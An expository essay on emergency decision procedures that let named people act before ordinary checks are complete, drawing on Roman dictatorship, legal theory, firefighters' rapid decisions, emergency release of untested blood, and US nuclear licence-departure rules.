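# Emergency decisions under time pressure: who may act, on what evidence, and how the decision is reviewed

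## What an emergency decision route is

Hospitals, power plants, airlines, armies and governments require checks before dangerous decisions. A laboratory tests blood before a doctor gives it to a patient, and a judge signs a warrant before the police search a house. These checks catch some mistakes, but they take time. Usually the delay does little harm. Occasionally, though, a patient bleeds to death or a fire reaches the stairwell before the check is finished, and waiting does more harm than the mistakes the check would have caught.

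Fields that often meet this problem tend to keep two procedures. The *ordinary route* is the normal way of making a decision, in which every check is complete before anyone acts. The *emergency decision route* is a procedure, set up in advance, that lets a named person act before the ordinary checks are complete. Setting it up in advance matters because the person then follows a rule written when there was time to think, instead of improvising by skipping checks when time is short.

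Whoever writes that rule has to compare the harm from faults the check would have found with the harm from the delay. This is fairly easy when a patient is losing blood fast, but not when a government faces a terrorist threat, and the middle of a crisis is a bad time to attempt it. In *Chaos and Rules*, an article on how constitutional states respond to violent crises, Gross (2003) argues that governments under threat are more likely than not to overreact.

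### The five parts

An emergency route begins with a *trigger*, the condition that must hold before anyone may use it. Without a trigger, the route becomes a quick way around any check people find tiresome. The condition must also be one that can end. Gross cites a United States Senate committee that reported in the 1970s that the country had been in a nearly continuous state of emergency since 1933, with about 470 pieces of emergency legislation still in force.

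*Predefined authority* is the power to decide in an emergency, which an organisation gives to a named role before the emergency begins. Without it people lose time settling who is in charge. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, describe a fire at an oil pumping station that drew in several fire departments. At first nobody was clearly in command, many decisions went to group consultation that stretched over hours, and the fire took a week to contain. (It was also far outside anything the local crews had seen, so the missing commander explains only part of this.)

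The *reduced evidence standard* is the smaller but stated set of facts that the decision-maker must still establish before acting. Fire officers call gathering those facts the "size-up". In theory it comes before any action, but in practice they sometimes cut it short. One commander in the same study was walking round a burning factory when he saw flames coming through a wall, and he ordered the hoses onto them at once. Another went down alone into a restaurant basement to find the fire before calling for a hose crew. He then had to climb several flights of stairs to fetch the crew and lead it back, which gave the fire more time to spread. When nobody has stated how much evidence is enough, each person has to decide alone and under pressure, and some will act without any evidence while others delay until they have all of it.

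*Bounded discretion* is freedom to choose the action within stated limits of purpose, scope and duration. Decision-makers need some freedom because an emergency seldom matches the one the rule-writers imagined. Without the limits, someone authorized to deal with one danger could do anything for as long as they can claim the danger continues.

The last part is *post-event review*, in which someone other than the person who made the decision must examine it after the emergency. In the strictest form, *approval afterwards*, the action lapses or is undone unless an authority confirms it by a deadline. Without review, nobody finds out whether the trigger was met, and the next person to use the route knows that nobody will check. Review does not guarantee learning. Gross quotes a 1987 speech in which US Supreme Court Justice William Brennan observed that after each security crisis the country had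 regretted its curbs on civil liberties as unnecessary, then imposed curbs again in the next crisis.

### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic had most of these parts. It normally divided executive power between two consuls, who could block each other and who left office after a year. When a war or a revolt seemed too urgent for that arrangement, the Senate could advise the consuls to name a dictator. One of the consuls then appointed someone other than himself. The dictator received a stated task, and his colleagues could not veto him. He was to step down when he had finished the task, or within six months at the latest.

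The people who judged that there was an emergency therefore did not gain the emergency power themselves. The dictator was also meant to end the threat and hand back the same constitution. Review was the weak point, because calling a former dictator to account for his actions in office seems to have been difficult. Rome relied on the deadline instead, which worked until Sulla took the office in 82 BC with no time limit. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and Rome abolished the dictatorship after his murder.

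### Can law provide for the exception?

Lawyers and political theorists still disagree about whether a state should write emergency power into its rules. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies*, a survey of the main national traditions, classifies their positions as legalist or extralegalist.

John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino give a legalist account in *The Law of the Exception* (2004). They trace many modern constitutional emergency clauses back to Rome. They take from the Roman design the separation between whoever declares the emergency and whoever wields the power, and the duty to restore the old order afterwards. They also describe a newer pattern, common in stable democracies, in which the legislature passes an ordinary statute giving the executive temporary special powers instead of using the constitutional clause. The legislature can then monitor how the executive uses the powers and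 take them back, and the courts stay open. Under either pattern, a constitution can contain one set of rules for normal times and another for emergencies, and govern the move between them.

Gross wrote a year earlier and so was not answering them, but he mainly criticizes the belief that makes such schemes attractive. He calls it the assumption of separation, meaning that a state can keep emergency measures apart from ordinary law and drop them when the danger passes. As evidence that the measures stay, he points out that courts cite emergency rulings as precedents, agencies created for a crisis outlive it, and the public gets used to powers that once shocked it. If he is right, a legal clause for emergencies slowly alters the law it was meant to protect. In *Constitutions of Exception*, Katz and McCubbins reach a related conclusion by different reasoning. They argue that clauses allowing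 a government to suspend the constitution threaten democratic stability.

Gross proposes instead to leave the prohibition in place and let officials break it openly. An official who believes that only an illegal act can avert a disaster may commit it, provided she admits what she did and explains why. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, what happens to her. It may prosecute her, remove her from office or leave her to pay damages. It may also ratify the act, for instance by passing an indemnity law. A jury's refusal to convict or a presidential pardon can have much the same effect. Gross argues that she will be slow to act because she cannot know in advance how the public will respond.

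His best example is Captain George Little of the US Navy. During the undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorised the seizure of certain ships sailing *to* French ports. President Adams's order to his captains also covered ships sailing *from* French ports, and Little seized a Danish ship that was leaving one. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that a presidential order could not make the seizure lawful, and it upheld the award of damages against Little himself. Congress later repaid him the damages, interest and charges. This left the rule intact, but Little had no assurance of repayment when he seized the ship.

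Legalists can raise several strong objections to this proposal, and several of the strongest appear in Gross's own article. A government that breaks the law teaches its officials and citizens to break it too, and that habit is much harder to undo than a bad emergency statute, which a legislature can repeal. Nothing compels an official who is already breaking the law to be candid about it. The proposal may even rely on the assumption of separation more than the schemes Gross attacks, since it supposes that illegality in a crisis will not spread into normal government. Ferejohn and Pasquino's reading of Rome suggests another objection, which is that Gross's official decides for herself that the emergency exists and then acts on her own finding.

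Gross replies that knowingly breaking the law, and having to explain it afterwards, restrains people more than a permissive clause does. He adds that courts can interpret rights more generously if they know that officials retain a last resort. And no drafter can list every catastrophe in advance. These arguments have some force. Politics can sometimes supply the check he wants, and *The political constitution of emergency powers* (2008) argues that political controls can at times take effect more quickly than legal ones. But the deterrent depends on officials being unsure whether they will be sanctioned, and Gross concedes that when people sue American federal officials for violating constitutional rights, the government now pays almost automatically. He also declines to define the "appropriate circumstances" for using his model, which an official deciding under pressure would need to know.

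The argument that nobody can foresee the exception is much weaker outside constitutional politics, because emergencies such as severe bleeding, engine failure and building fires recur in forms that people can describe beforehand. The argument still has some force for cases that no procedure anticipated. An organisation may be unable to set down in writing what someone should do in those cases, but it can still set down who may depart from the rules and to whom that person must answer.

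### How trained people decide in under a minute

Handing a decision to one person assumes that the person can decide well at speed. Textbook methods are far too slow to use during a fire, because the decision-maker must list the options, score each one on every dimension that matters and choose the one with the highest total.

In 1985 Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire officers, with an average of 23 years of service, about difficult incidents they had handled. The team identified 156 decision points, moments at which the officer could have done something else, and asked what options the officer had considered at each. They found signs that the officer had compared options side by side at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew from that what to do. Most of the decisions took less than a minute, and many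 of the officers did not think they had made decisions.

Klein and colleagues call this recognition-primed decision making. The officer matches what he sees to a pattern he has learned from earlier fires. From the pattern he knows which goals are realistic, which signs to watch, what should happen next and what to do first. If he has any doubt about the action, he imagines carrying it out to see where it might go wrong. He then carries it out, adjusts it or drops it for the next one.

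One commander arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman hung face down across the supports of a road sign. The standard rescue harness fastened from the front, and when he pictured his crew turning her over, he saw that they might drop her. He rejected it, along with a second standard strap that had the same fault. Then he thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind, and he ordered that, having taken less than a minute to decide. The belt was too big and she slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better. Considering options one at a time had given him a workable choice in time, but not the best one available.

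Knowing familiar patterns also helps when a situation doesn't match them. Another officer was spraying what he thought was the source of a house fire, but the water had little effect, and the house was growing very hot and oddly quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered his crew out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. The researchers thought, more plausibly, that he had reacted to a combination of heat, quiet and weak response to water that did not fit an ordinary house fire.

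The study relied on officers' memories of events, a few of them more than five years old. When an officer could name no alternative, the interviewers sometimes suggested one, and nobody formally measured whether different coders would classify the answers alike. The study also examined how officers decided, not how often they were right. But the interviewers looked first for deliberate comparison and considered other explanations only when they failed to find it, so their method was biased against the result they got. The pumping station fire also supports that result, because the crews there had no experience of similar fires to draw on, and recognition accounted for only 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 elsewhere.

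Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how badly expert intuition can fail, and he and Klein expected to disagree about when to trust it. They mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that fast expert judgement becomes reliable when the setting is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting mostly meets these conditions, as does neonatal nursing, where experienced nurses could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Picking individual shares and forecasting politics years ahead do not meet them, even when the forecaster is senior.

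Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

Two of their findings apply directly to emergency routes. The first is that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement is sound, so feeling sure is no substitute for meeting the reduced evidence standard. The second is that skill in one task does not carry over to a related one. A firefighter with decades of experience of house fires has had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when its steel has lost its heat shielding. Real emergencies of a given kind are often rare, so the person with predefined authority may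 never have faced one. Rehearsal can supply part of the missing practice if the exercise contains the cues that the real event would.

### Admissible and degraded decisions

An *admissible fast decision* is one that a person or system takes under predefined authority, on the evidence still required, within the limits, and open to review. Admissibility does not depend on the result. The commander on the overpass chose a belt that did not hold, but his decision was admissible because he was in charge, had looked at how the woman was lying and could explain himself afterwards. Gross's official falls outside the definition even if the public later thanks her, because nobody gave her the authority beforehand. This is consistent with Gross's account, in which ratification may spare the official without making the act lawful.

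A *degraded decision* is fast because somebody dropped a check without authorisation, or because the organisation kept an approver who has no real chance to check. In the first case, a reviewer can find the gap, such as a missing test or signature. In the second, the signature is present, but a person with four seconds to confirm a machine's recommendation, and no other information, cannot do what the ordinary route expects of an approver. More time would help, though perhaps less than one would hope. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people grow more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, so an approver who has watched a machine be right for months may stop checking even when there is time, and the log will record an approval either way.

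## Hospitals: giving blood before it has been tested for compatibility

When a patient is bleeding to death, doctors can transfuse *uncrossmatched* red blood cells, which the laboratory has not yet tested against the patient's own blood. Researchers have measured how often these transfusions do harm and how much harm delay does, so we can put numbers on the comparison between acting early and waiting that every emergency route involves.

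### What the tests prevent

Red blood cells carry molecules called antigens on their surface. Group A cells carry antigen A, group B cells carry antigen B, AB cells carry both and O cells carry neither. People have antibodies against whichever of the two their own cells lack, even if they have never received anyone else's blood. If a group O patient receives group A cells, these antibodies bind to the new cells and destroy them inside the blood vessels. This destruction of red cells, called *haemolysis*, releases substances that can kill the patient. Group O cells carry neither antigen, so they do not provoke this reaction in patients of any group.

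There are several hundred other red cell antigens. Most people have no antibodies to them, but pregnancy or an earlier transfusion can cause them to form. These antibodies usually do less damage, because the liver and spleen clear the affected cells without spilling much of their contents into the blood. One of these antigens, RhD, needs special care because an RhD-negative person who receives RhD-positive cells may become *sensitised*, which means forming antibodies to RhD. If that person later becomes pregnant with an RhD-positive fetus, the antibodies can attack the fetus's blood.

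The laboratory normally does three tests, and *Use of Uncrossmatched Erythrocytes in Emergency Bleeding Situations* (Yazer, Waters and Spinella, 2018) gives the time each one takes. Typing establishes the patient's blood group in about 15 minutes and prevents the dangerous ABO reaction. An antibody screen looks for less common antibodies and takes up to 45 minutes. The crossmatch then checks a particular donor's unit against the patient. If the patient has no record of unexpected antibodies and the new screen finds none, a computer can do this in about 5 minutes. Otherwise, staff must identify the antibody, find units that lack the matching antigen and mix the patient's plasma with a sample from each, a process that has no fixed duration. A patient without unexpected antibodies can have crossmatched blood about an hour after the sample arrives.

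Before any of this, staff compare the name on the tube with the name on the request. If the names differ, they destroy the sample, because tubes fairly commonly contain blood from someone other than the person on the label.

### An emergency release, step by step

The University of Washington Medical Center's *Emergency Release of Blood Products* (2016) describes one hospital's procedure. To prepare for emergencies, the laboratory keeps group O units, each labeled as uncrossmatched, in monitored refrigerators. Beside each unit it stores a short sealed piece of the unit's tubing, so that the donor's blood inside can be tested later.

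A request may come by telephone, in person or through the hospital's ordering system, but a physician must authorise it. The technologist writes down the patient's name and record number, the location, the ordering physician and the products wanted, and reads the order back to the caller. The technologist then looks up the patient's history. If the laboratory already has enough information for the five-minute computer crossmatch, it sends crossmatched blood, as long as this causes no delay. If the history shows a dangerous antibody, the laboratory asks the patient's doctor whether the transfusion can wait for matching units.

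In most emergencies the laboratory has no such information and sends group O cells. It gives RhD-negative units to anyone it knows to be RhD-negative, to females under 50 and to children under 15, and RhD-positive units to nearly everyone else. When RhD-negative stock runs low, or one emergency has used more than six such units, the laboratory's on-call physician must approve a switch to RhD-positive. Other hospitals set tighter limits. *Status survey of uncrossmatched type O suspended RBCs* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese hospital where only an authorised emergency-department doctor may start the process, and for no more than 4 units.

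Staff still check identity. The technologist inspects each unit and, if there is time, attaches a label with the patient's name and number; otherwise, a nurse attaches one at the bedside. Some hospitals keep blood in the emergency department. *Remote Dispensing of Emergency Release Red Blood Cells (2022)* describes one such system, in which nurses had to give the patient's identification, if known, before taking a unit out of the refrigerator.

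Staff should also draw a sample before the first transfusion, since donor cells in a later sample can interfere with blood typing. In *Massive hemorrhage and emergency transfusion*, a chapter of the Canadian blood service's clinical guide, Trudeau, Dawe and Shih call for a properly labelled sample in every case. They warn that the risk of a fatal ABO mix-up is high when staff treat injured patients in a hurry.

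The physician signs a form that comes with the blood, stating that the patient's condition justifies transfusion before testing is complete. If the physician is too busy treating the patient to sign, another member of staff may sign for receipt, and the laboratory's managers obtain the physician's signature later. Management then reviews the completed form.

Meanwhile the laboratory tests the patient's sample, and can test the stored pieces of tubing against it. If it finds a unit already released is incompatible, it must immediately tell the ordering physician and its own medical director. Once a second test has confirmed the patient's blood group, the patient should be switched to that group, however many O units they have already received. *Visual evidence of a hemolytic transfusion reaction identified by blood bank testing* (Canver, Cushing and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which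 this later testing revealed a reaction. The patient had antibodies to two antigens, and each of the two emergency units carried one of those antigens.

### The American rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates blood as a drug. Its rule for emergencies, 21 CFR 606.151(e) in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), requires a laboratory's standard procedures to include "procedures to expedite transfusion in life-threatening emergencies". The laboratory must keep a record of every such incident, with complete documentation justifying the emergency action, and a physician must sign it. A separate provision on records allows the requesting physician to sign before or after the blood is released. The Code's *Compatibility testing* section (1975) still had the same wording in February 2026.

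The draft rule described the emergency procedures as "modified" and "safe". Seven commenters objected that a laboratory with no time to finish its tests cannot know that the blood is as safe as usual. In the preamble to its *Final Regulations for Collection, Processing and Storage* (1975), the FDA agreed that any emergency procedure gives only limited assurance and deleted both words. It added that "procedures" covers administrative steps as well as the technical method of crossmatching.

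The paragraph leaves the hospital to define a life-threatening emergency and decide which checks staff must still do during one. The physician who signs the justification can be the one who ordered the blood, so the signature makes someone accountable but is not strictly a post-event review. Federal rules do require the facility to investigate every reported adverse reaction thoroughly. If a transfusion reaction is fatal, the facility that did the compatibility tests must notify the FDA as soon as possible and send a written report within seven days. The federal duty to investigate therefore begins after a bad outcome, whereas the Seattle hospital's managers review the form after every release.

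The FDA has taken a similar approach to tests for infection. On 11 September 2001, expecting many casualties from that day's attacks, it issued a policy statement explaining how blood centres could release units before completing tests for HIV, hepatitis and other infections (FDA, 2001). The label had to read "For Emergency Use Only" and list the missing tests, and the centre had to complete them as soon as possible.

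### How often untested blood does harm

Yazer and colleagues cite a review by Boisen and others that pooled 11 studies, in which 2,906 patients received 10,916 uncrossmatched units and 4 patients (0.1%) had detectable haemolysis. More recently, *Pragmatic O-Positive Whole-blood RandoMizaTion in male trauma Patients (POWeR-MTP)* (2025), a trial report, cites a meta-analysis of more than 60,000 transfusions. Nineteen of them went to patients with a significant antibody against the blood, and one of the nineteen caused haemolysis.

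The rate of haemolysis is low because a patient must have a significant antibody, receive red cells carrying the matching antigen, and then react to them. In a study by Goodell and colleagues, 17 of the 262 patients who received uncrossmatched cells had a significant antibody. Seven of the 17 received units carrying the matching antigen. One of the seven then had laboratory results that suggested haemolysis, though these had other possible causes.

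Radkay, Triulzi and Yazer (2012), in *Low risk of hemolysis after transfusion of uncrossmatched red blood cells*, reported similar results from Pennsylvania. Over about nine months, 218 patients received 1,065 uncrossmatched units. Seven patients had active antibodies when they were transfused, and one of them, a 72-year-old man with intestinal bleeding, had a haemolytic reaction. He died within a week, though it is unclear how much the reaction contributed.

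These figures probably miss some reactions. Radkay and colleagues worked from old records of patients whom nobody had monitored specifically for haemolysis, and they could not tell whether the patients with antibodies had received incompatible units. Severe injury also changes the same laboratory markers as haemolysis, which makes a reaction hard to recognise in a trauma patient. But I would be surprised if better monitoring uncovered many deaths.

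Group O blood can occasionally harm the patient. *Fatal cold agglutinin-induced haemolytic anaemia* reports on a severely anaemic patient whose antibodies reacted with an antigen that group O red cells carry in large amounts. The doctors followed the emergency guidelines, and the patient died within hours. A single case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that group O blood, though called "universal", is not safe for every patient.

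Sensitisation to RhD is much more common than haemolysis. About 80% of healthy RhD-negative volunteers form antibodies after receiving RhD-positive cells. Yazer and colleagues put the rate at roughly 10 to 25% in trauma patients, the 2025 trial report cites 7.8%, and Trudeau and colleagues mention rates as high as 50% in trauma patients of childbearing age. The effect on later pregnancies matters most. *Estimating the risks of prehospital transfusion of D‐positive whole blood* modelled a policy of giving only RhD-positive blood to bleeding patients in England before they reach hospital. It predicted one fetal death or disability for every 500 transfusions to females who could still have children, or about one every five years.

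Doctors can try to prevent sensitisation afterwards by injecting Rh immunoglobulin, ideally within 72 hours. But a standard vial neutralises only about 15 ml of red cells and a unit contains about 200 ml, so each unit needs around 14 vials. It is far easier to keep RhD-negative blood for the patients who need it.

### What a minute of delay costs

The best-known estimate comes from *Every Minute Counts* (Meyer, Vincent and colleagues, 2017), which used data from PROPPR, a trial that compared two ratios of blood products in 680 severely injured patients at 12 North American trauma centres. The median time from the call to the blood bank until the first cooler of blood reached the bedside was 8 minutes. After adjustment for injury severity, condition on arrival, intensity of early treatment and trial arm, each extra minute was associated with 5% higher odds of death within 24 hours (95% confidence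 interval 1 to 10%).

In the trial, 14.7% of patients died within 24 hours. From that starting point, a 5% rise in the odds from one more minute raises the risk to about 15.3%, an increase of about 0.6 percentage points.

The trial did not assign waiting times at random, so hospitals or patients with longer waits may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The centres had shown that they could deliver blood within ten minutes, and the pattern may be different at slower hospitals. *Time to early resuscitative intervention association with mortality in trauma patients* found a smaller effect in 1,504 matched patients. The odds of death within 24 hours rose by 1.5% for each minute before early treatment.

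Military data also link delay to higher mortality, but less consistently. *Pre‐hospital transfusion of red blood cells. Part 2* (2020), a systematic review, includes a cohort in which 3% of casualties who received blood within 15 minutes of rescue died within 24 hours, compared with 21% of those treated later. Casualties who received it 16 to 20 minutes after rescue did no better than those who waited longer. Delay very likely kills some bleeding patients, but the added risk of death from each minute is uncertain by a factor of several.

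### When to skip the test

The decision rule is to skip a check when the expected harm of waiting exceeds the chance that the check would have changed the decision, multiplied by the harm of acting wrongly. In symbols, skip it when

*W* > *p* × *H*

where *W* is the expected harm of waiting, *p* is the chance that the check would have changed the decision and *H* is the harm of acting wrongly.

For a patient who is bleeding to death and has no known antibodies, *p* is about 2.7%, because testing would have ruled out the blood that 7 of 262 patients received in Goodell's study. One of those seven may have had a haemolytic reaction. If every such reaction were fatal, which is far too pessimistic, *H* would be one in seven, and the risk of death from untested blood, *p* × *H*, would be 0.38%. On Meyer and colleagues' central estimate, a minute of waiting adds about 0.6 percentage points to the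 risk of death. Waiting therefore becomes more dangerous than giving untested blood after about 37 seconds, and the full set of tests takes an hour.

The table repeats the calculation with other figures. Each calculation starts from the 14.7% risk of death in PROPPR and counts every haemolytic reaction as a death. The last column uses the low end of Meyer and colleagues' confidence interval.

| Bleeding patient | Risk from untested blood | Break-even wait at 5% per minute | Break-even wait at 1% per minute |
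|---|---|---|---|
| No known antibodies, rate from the pooled review | 0.14% | 13 seconds | 1 minute |
| No known antibodies, rate from Goodell's study | 0.38% | 37 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Known antibodies, rate from Goodell's study (1 in 17) | 5.9% | 8 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Known antibodies, rate from the Pennsylvania study (1 in 7) | 14% | 18 minutes | 87 minutes |

For patients with no known antibodies, the answer is the same in every column of the table. For patients with known antibodies, the decision is much less clear. The figures are too weak to guide hospital practice, because the longer waits in the table are well beyond those Meyer and colleagues observed and each of the two rates is based on a single reaction. They do help explain why the Seattle laboratory telephones the doctor when a patient has known antibodies.

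For a patient who is stable after an operation but has a low blood count, an hour's wait adds almost nothing to the risk of death, so *W* is close to zero. The patient may not need blood at all, since Trudeau and colleagues report that waiting to transfuse until haemoglobin falls to 70 or 80 grams per litre works at least as well as transfusing earlier in many groups of patients. Untested blood still carries a risk, which may be higher if the patient has had transfusions before. Yazer and colleagues caution that the low rates of haemolysis all come from emergencies and may not hold for stable patients. The laboratory should therefore finish its tests before any transfusion.

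If a test takes an hour, giving untested blood becomes the safer choice when waiting that hour would add more to the risk of death than the blood does. On the pessimistic assumption above, the threshold is an added risk of between 1 in 730 and 1 in 260. The true threshold is lower because most haemolytic reactions are not fatal. *Serological and Clinical Evaluation of Incompatible Crossmatches Encountered in Pre-transfusion Testing* (2026) suggests that *p* may be lower too, at least for a single unit, as only 46 of 34,631 crossmatches (0.13%) proved incompatible. For a patient who is bleeding steadily but is not yet in shock, the risk of waiting could be above or below the threshold, so the doctor has to judge.

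The rule also explains why hospitals keep some checks. Comparing a name with a label takes seconds, mix-ups are common and an ABO error can kill, so *p* × *H* is large and *W* is tiny. Hospitals can safely postpone typing only because they send group O. If they sent whatever unit was nearest, typing would often change the decision, and skipping it would be reckless.

### Blood released and not needed

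The calculation leaves out other patients who may need the same blood. About 18% of American red cell donors are RhD-negative, and fewer are also group O. Alswied and Flegel (2026), in *Improved allocation strategies for red cell units of blood group O*, examined 378,855 red cell transfusions in a US database and found that 54.5% of O RhD-negative units went to patients of other groups. Emergencies do not explain all of these transfusions. Hospitals transfused 41% of their O RhD-negative units more than 35 days after collection, compared with 18.7% of units of other groups, which suggests that staff held many in reserve and used them only when they were close to expiring.

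Some waste is unavoidable because nobody can identify in advance exactly who will need a massive transfusion. According to Trudeau and colleagues, clinical judgement alone is only about 65% sensitive and 65% specific. The bedside ABC score identifies 75% of the patients who will need one and correctly rules out 86% of those who will not. If 10 of every 100 injured patients needed a massive transfusion, the score would flag 7 or 8 of them along with 12 or 13 others, so more than half of the alarms would be false. A false alarm does little harm if the blood stays cold and goes back into stock, but more if someone transfuses it just because it is available.

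Hospitals can audit this by linking each release to the patient's age, sex, blood group and outcome. *Optimizing O red blood cell concentrate usage in the emergency department* did so for 193 patients who received uncrossmatched O units at one hospital between 2008 and 2022. Only 27 were women under 45 and 9 were males under 20, so most patients had no future pregnancy to protect. A fifth already had a known blood group before they arrived. The Seattle form supports a similar check, because staff cross out, initial and date any listed unit that they did not issue. Trudeau and colleagues encourage teams to discuss every activation of the massive bleeding protocol afterwards, including those that went well. (Overuse of emergency access to patient records poses a similar problem for auditors.)

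Doctors will learn to hesitate if an audit counts only unnecessary emergency releases. *National Assessment of Opportunities for Improvement in Preventable Trauma Deaths*, a Korean review, looked at patients whose deaths from bleeding were preventable. More than a quarter had received no blood, and the others had waited a median of 1 hour 31 minutes for their first transfusion. Hospitals will find such cases only if they also review patients for whom nobody used emergency release.

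## Nuclear plants: operators who may depart from the licence

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, lets a crew depart from the plant's licence in an emergency, much as a pilot may depart from flight rules. A senior operator must approve the action first. Severe reactor accidents are rare and differ from one another, so the crew has no risk figures like those hospitals have from giving untested blood to thousands of patients.

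### What the licence requires

Before a company may run a reactor, it has to analyse how the plant would behave in normal operation and in a range of accidents. From this analysis it draws up *technical specifications*, detailed operating limits that become part of the licence. Federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, list what the specifications must contain.

Under the eCFR's *Technical specifications* section, safety limits cap important quantities to protect the physical barriers that contain radioactive material. If the plant exceeds a limit, the crew must shut the reactor down, and the company may not restart it until the NRC agrees. Other specifications set the points at which automatic protection must act and the tests that staff must carry out on equipment. *Limiting conditions for operation* set the minimum equipment that must be working. If the plant falls below that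 minimum, the crew must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy written into the specifications.

Many reactors have accumulators, tanks of borated water under nitrogen pressure that empty into the reactor if the reactor's pressure drops. Under the standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, which the NRC cites in its guidance on reporting events, the crew has 72 hours to correct the boron concentration in one accumulator if it is outside its limits. If the crew fails to do so, it has another 6 hours to stop the reactor. If two or more accumulators are out of action, the crew has 7 hours to stop the reactor.

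These limits rest on analysis that can miss situations. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. During the accident, operators had to shut off the accumulators while the reactor was still at substantial pressure, because otherwise nitrogen could have followed the accumulators' water into the core. The technical specifications prohibited this, and nobody had foreseen the need for it when the NRC licensed the plant.

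*Publication of Proposed Rule on Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications* (Denton, 1982) explains why the NRC wanted a new rule. Several failures at once can bring emergency procedures into conflict, or an accident can take a different course from the one a procedure was written for. A routine equipment test can also fall due during an emergency, when it would distract the crew or take a needed pump out of service. At the time, NRC regulations allowed no departure from the licence under any circumstances, and companies were reluctant to break their licences even for safety.

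The NRC could have kept the prohibition and forgiven justified breaches afterwards, as Gross proposes for public officials. Gross wants officials to hesitate, because governments tend to overreact. A reactor crew that hesitates can lose the time in which it could still cool the core, so the case for written permission is stronger here.

But Three Mile Island also showed that operators can misjudge an emergency. The crew misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. A rule that lets operators depart from the licence depends on operators understanding the plant when its behaviour is most confusing. Public Service Indiana, a utility that supported the rule, argued in its comments that operators were by then better selected and trained.

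### The clause, phrase by phrase

Paragraph (x) of section 50.54 in the eCFR, which the NRC adopted in 1983, allows a licensee (the company that holds the licence) to take "reasonable action" that departs from a licence condition or technical specification in an emergency, but does not require it to. Utility Workers Union of America, Local 1-2 (1982), and Arkansas Power & Light both commented on the proposal. Arkansas Power & Light worried that the NRC might punish a company for not using the clause, and asked the NRC to state that not using it would never count as a violation.

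The action must be "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety". The NRC did not intend the paragraph for cases in which there is time to amend the licence. The paragraph does not define an emergency or require the plant to have declared one of the formal emergency classes in its emergency plan. The reporting rules list departures made without such a declaration under "non-emergency events". This leaves much to judgement, but a crew may need to act before anyone has had time to classify the accident.

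The union asked whether "the public" included its own members at Consolidated Edison's Unit 2. It was worried that anyone working in the containment building could be caught in the spray from an automatic system, which releases boric acid when pressure rises too far and adds sodium hydroxide after two minutes. Under the later reporting guidance, "public health and safety" included plant personnel.

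The crew must also find that no action within the licence "that can provide adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent". Under this reduced evidence standard, the crew does not have to prove that no permitted action exists, which might take hours of analysis, but it must consider the permitted actions it can readily think of. If one of them would protect the public well enough, the crew must use it, even if breaking the licence would be quicker or cheaper.

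The clause sets no time limit, but its conditions seem to imply one, because a departure is no longer justified once the crew finds an adequate permitted action or the NRC has time to change the licence. Only Congress or the President can establish a national security emergency, which the same section covers in a separate clause. Under paragraph (x), by contrast, the same people judge that there is an emergency and act on it, an arrangement the Romans avoided.

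### Who must approve

Paragraph (y) requires approval "as a minimum, by a licensed senior operator" before the action. Once a plant has closed for good and certified that its fuel is out of the reactor, a certified fuel handler may approve the action instead.

The 1982 draft required a licensed operator who wanted to depart from the licence to obtain a senior operator's concurrence, but read literally it placed no such duty on an employee without a licence. The final wording closes this gap by covering any action the licensee takes under the clause. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky had wanted senior operators to make the decision themselves, because he understood that ordinary reactor operators were not trained or tested on the reasons for the technical specifications and their importance.

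Two utilities, Arkansas Power & Light and Consumers Power, agreed with Gilinsky. Florida Power & Light wanted the rule to say that an operator "should", not "shall", obtain approval, to give companies more flexibility. The NRC kept the requirement. Getting approval before acting takes a little time, but control rooms already work under a senior operator, so the delay should usually be short.

According to the NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice, the senior operator is only the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure from the licence. If more senior company staff are available, the decision passes to them, and they need neither a senior operator's licence nor a senior operator's agreement. This keeps the chain of command clear, but it can move the decision from someone who has studied the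 reasons for the limits to someone who has not. A company may require both people to agree, as did an industry template that the NRC approved in 2004.

The NRC chose not to take part in the decision. A group that reviewed the lessons of Three Mile Island for the agency had recommended that the most senior company and NRC staff available should both have to agree to a departure. The Commission gave three reasons for leaving its staff out. Their approval would amount to amending the licence without the proper procedure, it would shift responsibility for safety away from the company, and the NRC employee on site might not be qualified to judge the action.

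### Reporting and review

When a crew departs from the technical specifications, the plant must call the NRC's operations centre as soon as practical and within one hour, under the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. If the plant has declared an emergency class, it must report that within an hour of the declaration. As the event continues, it must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments, whether its protective measures are working and any plant behaviour it does not understand. The NRC can also ask it to keep the line open.

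The eCFR's *Licensee event report system* gives the company 60 days after discovering the event to send a written report. The report must describe the event clearly enough for a reader who knows commercial reactors but not that particular plant. It must give times, failed equipment, the causes of any human errors, the consequences for safety and the steps the company will take to prevent a repeat. It does not have to explain why no permitted action was apparent, although that is the main thing a reviewer would want to know. The NRC can ask for more information if it needs it.

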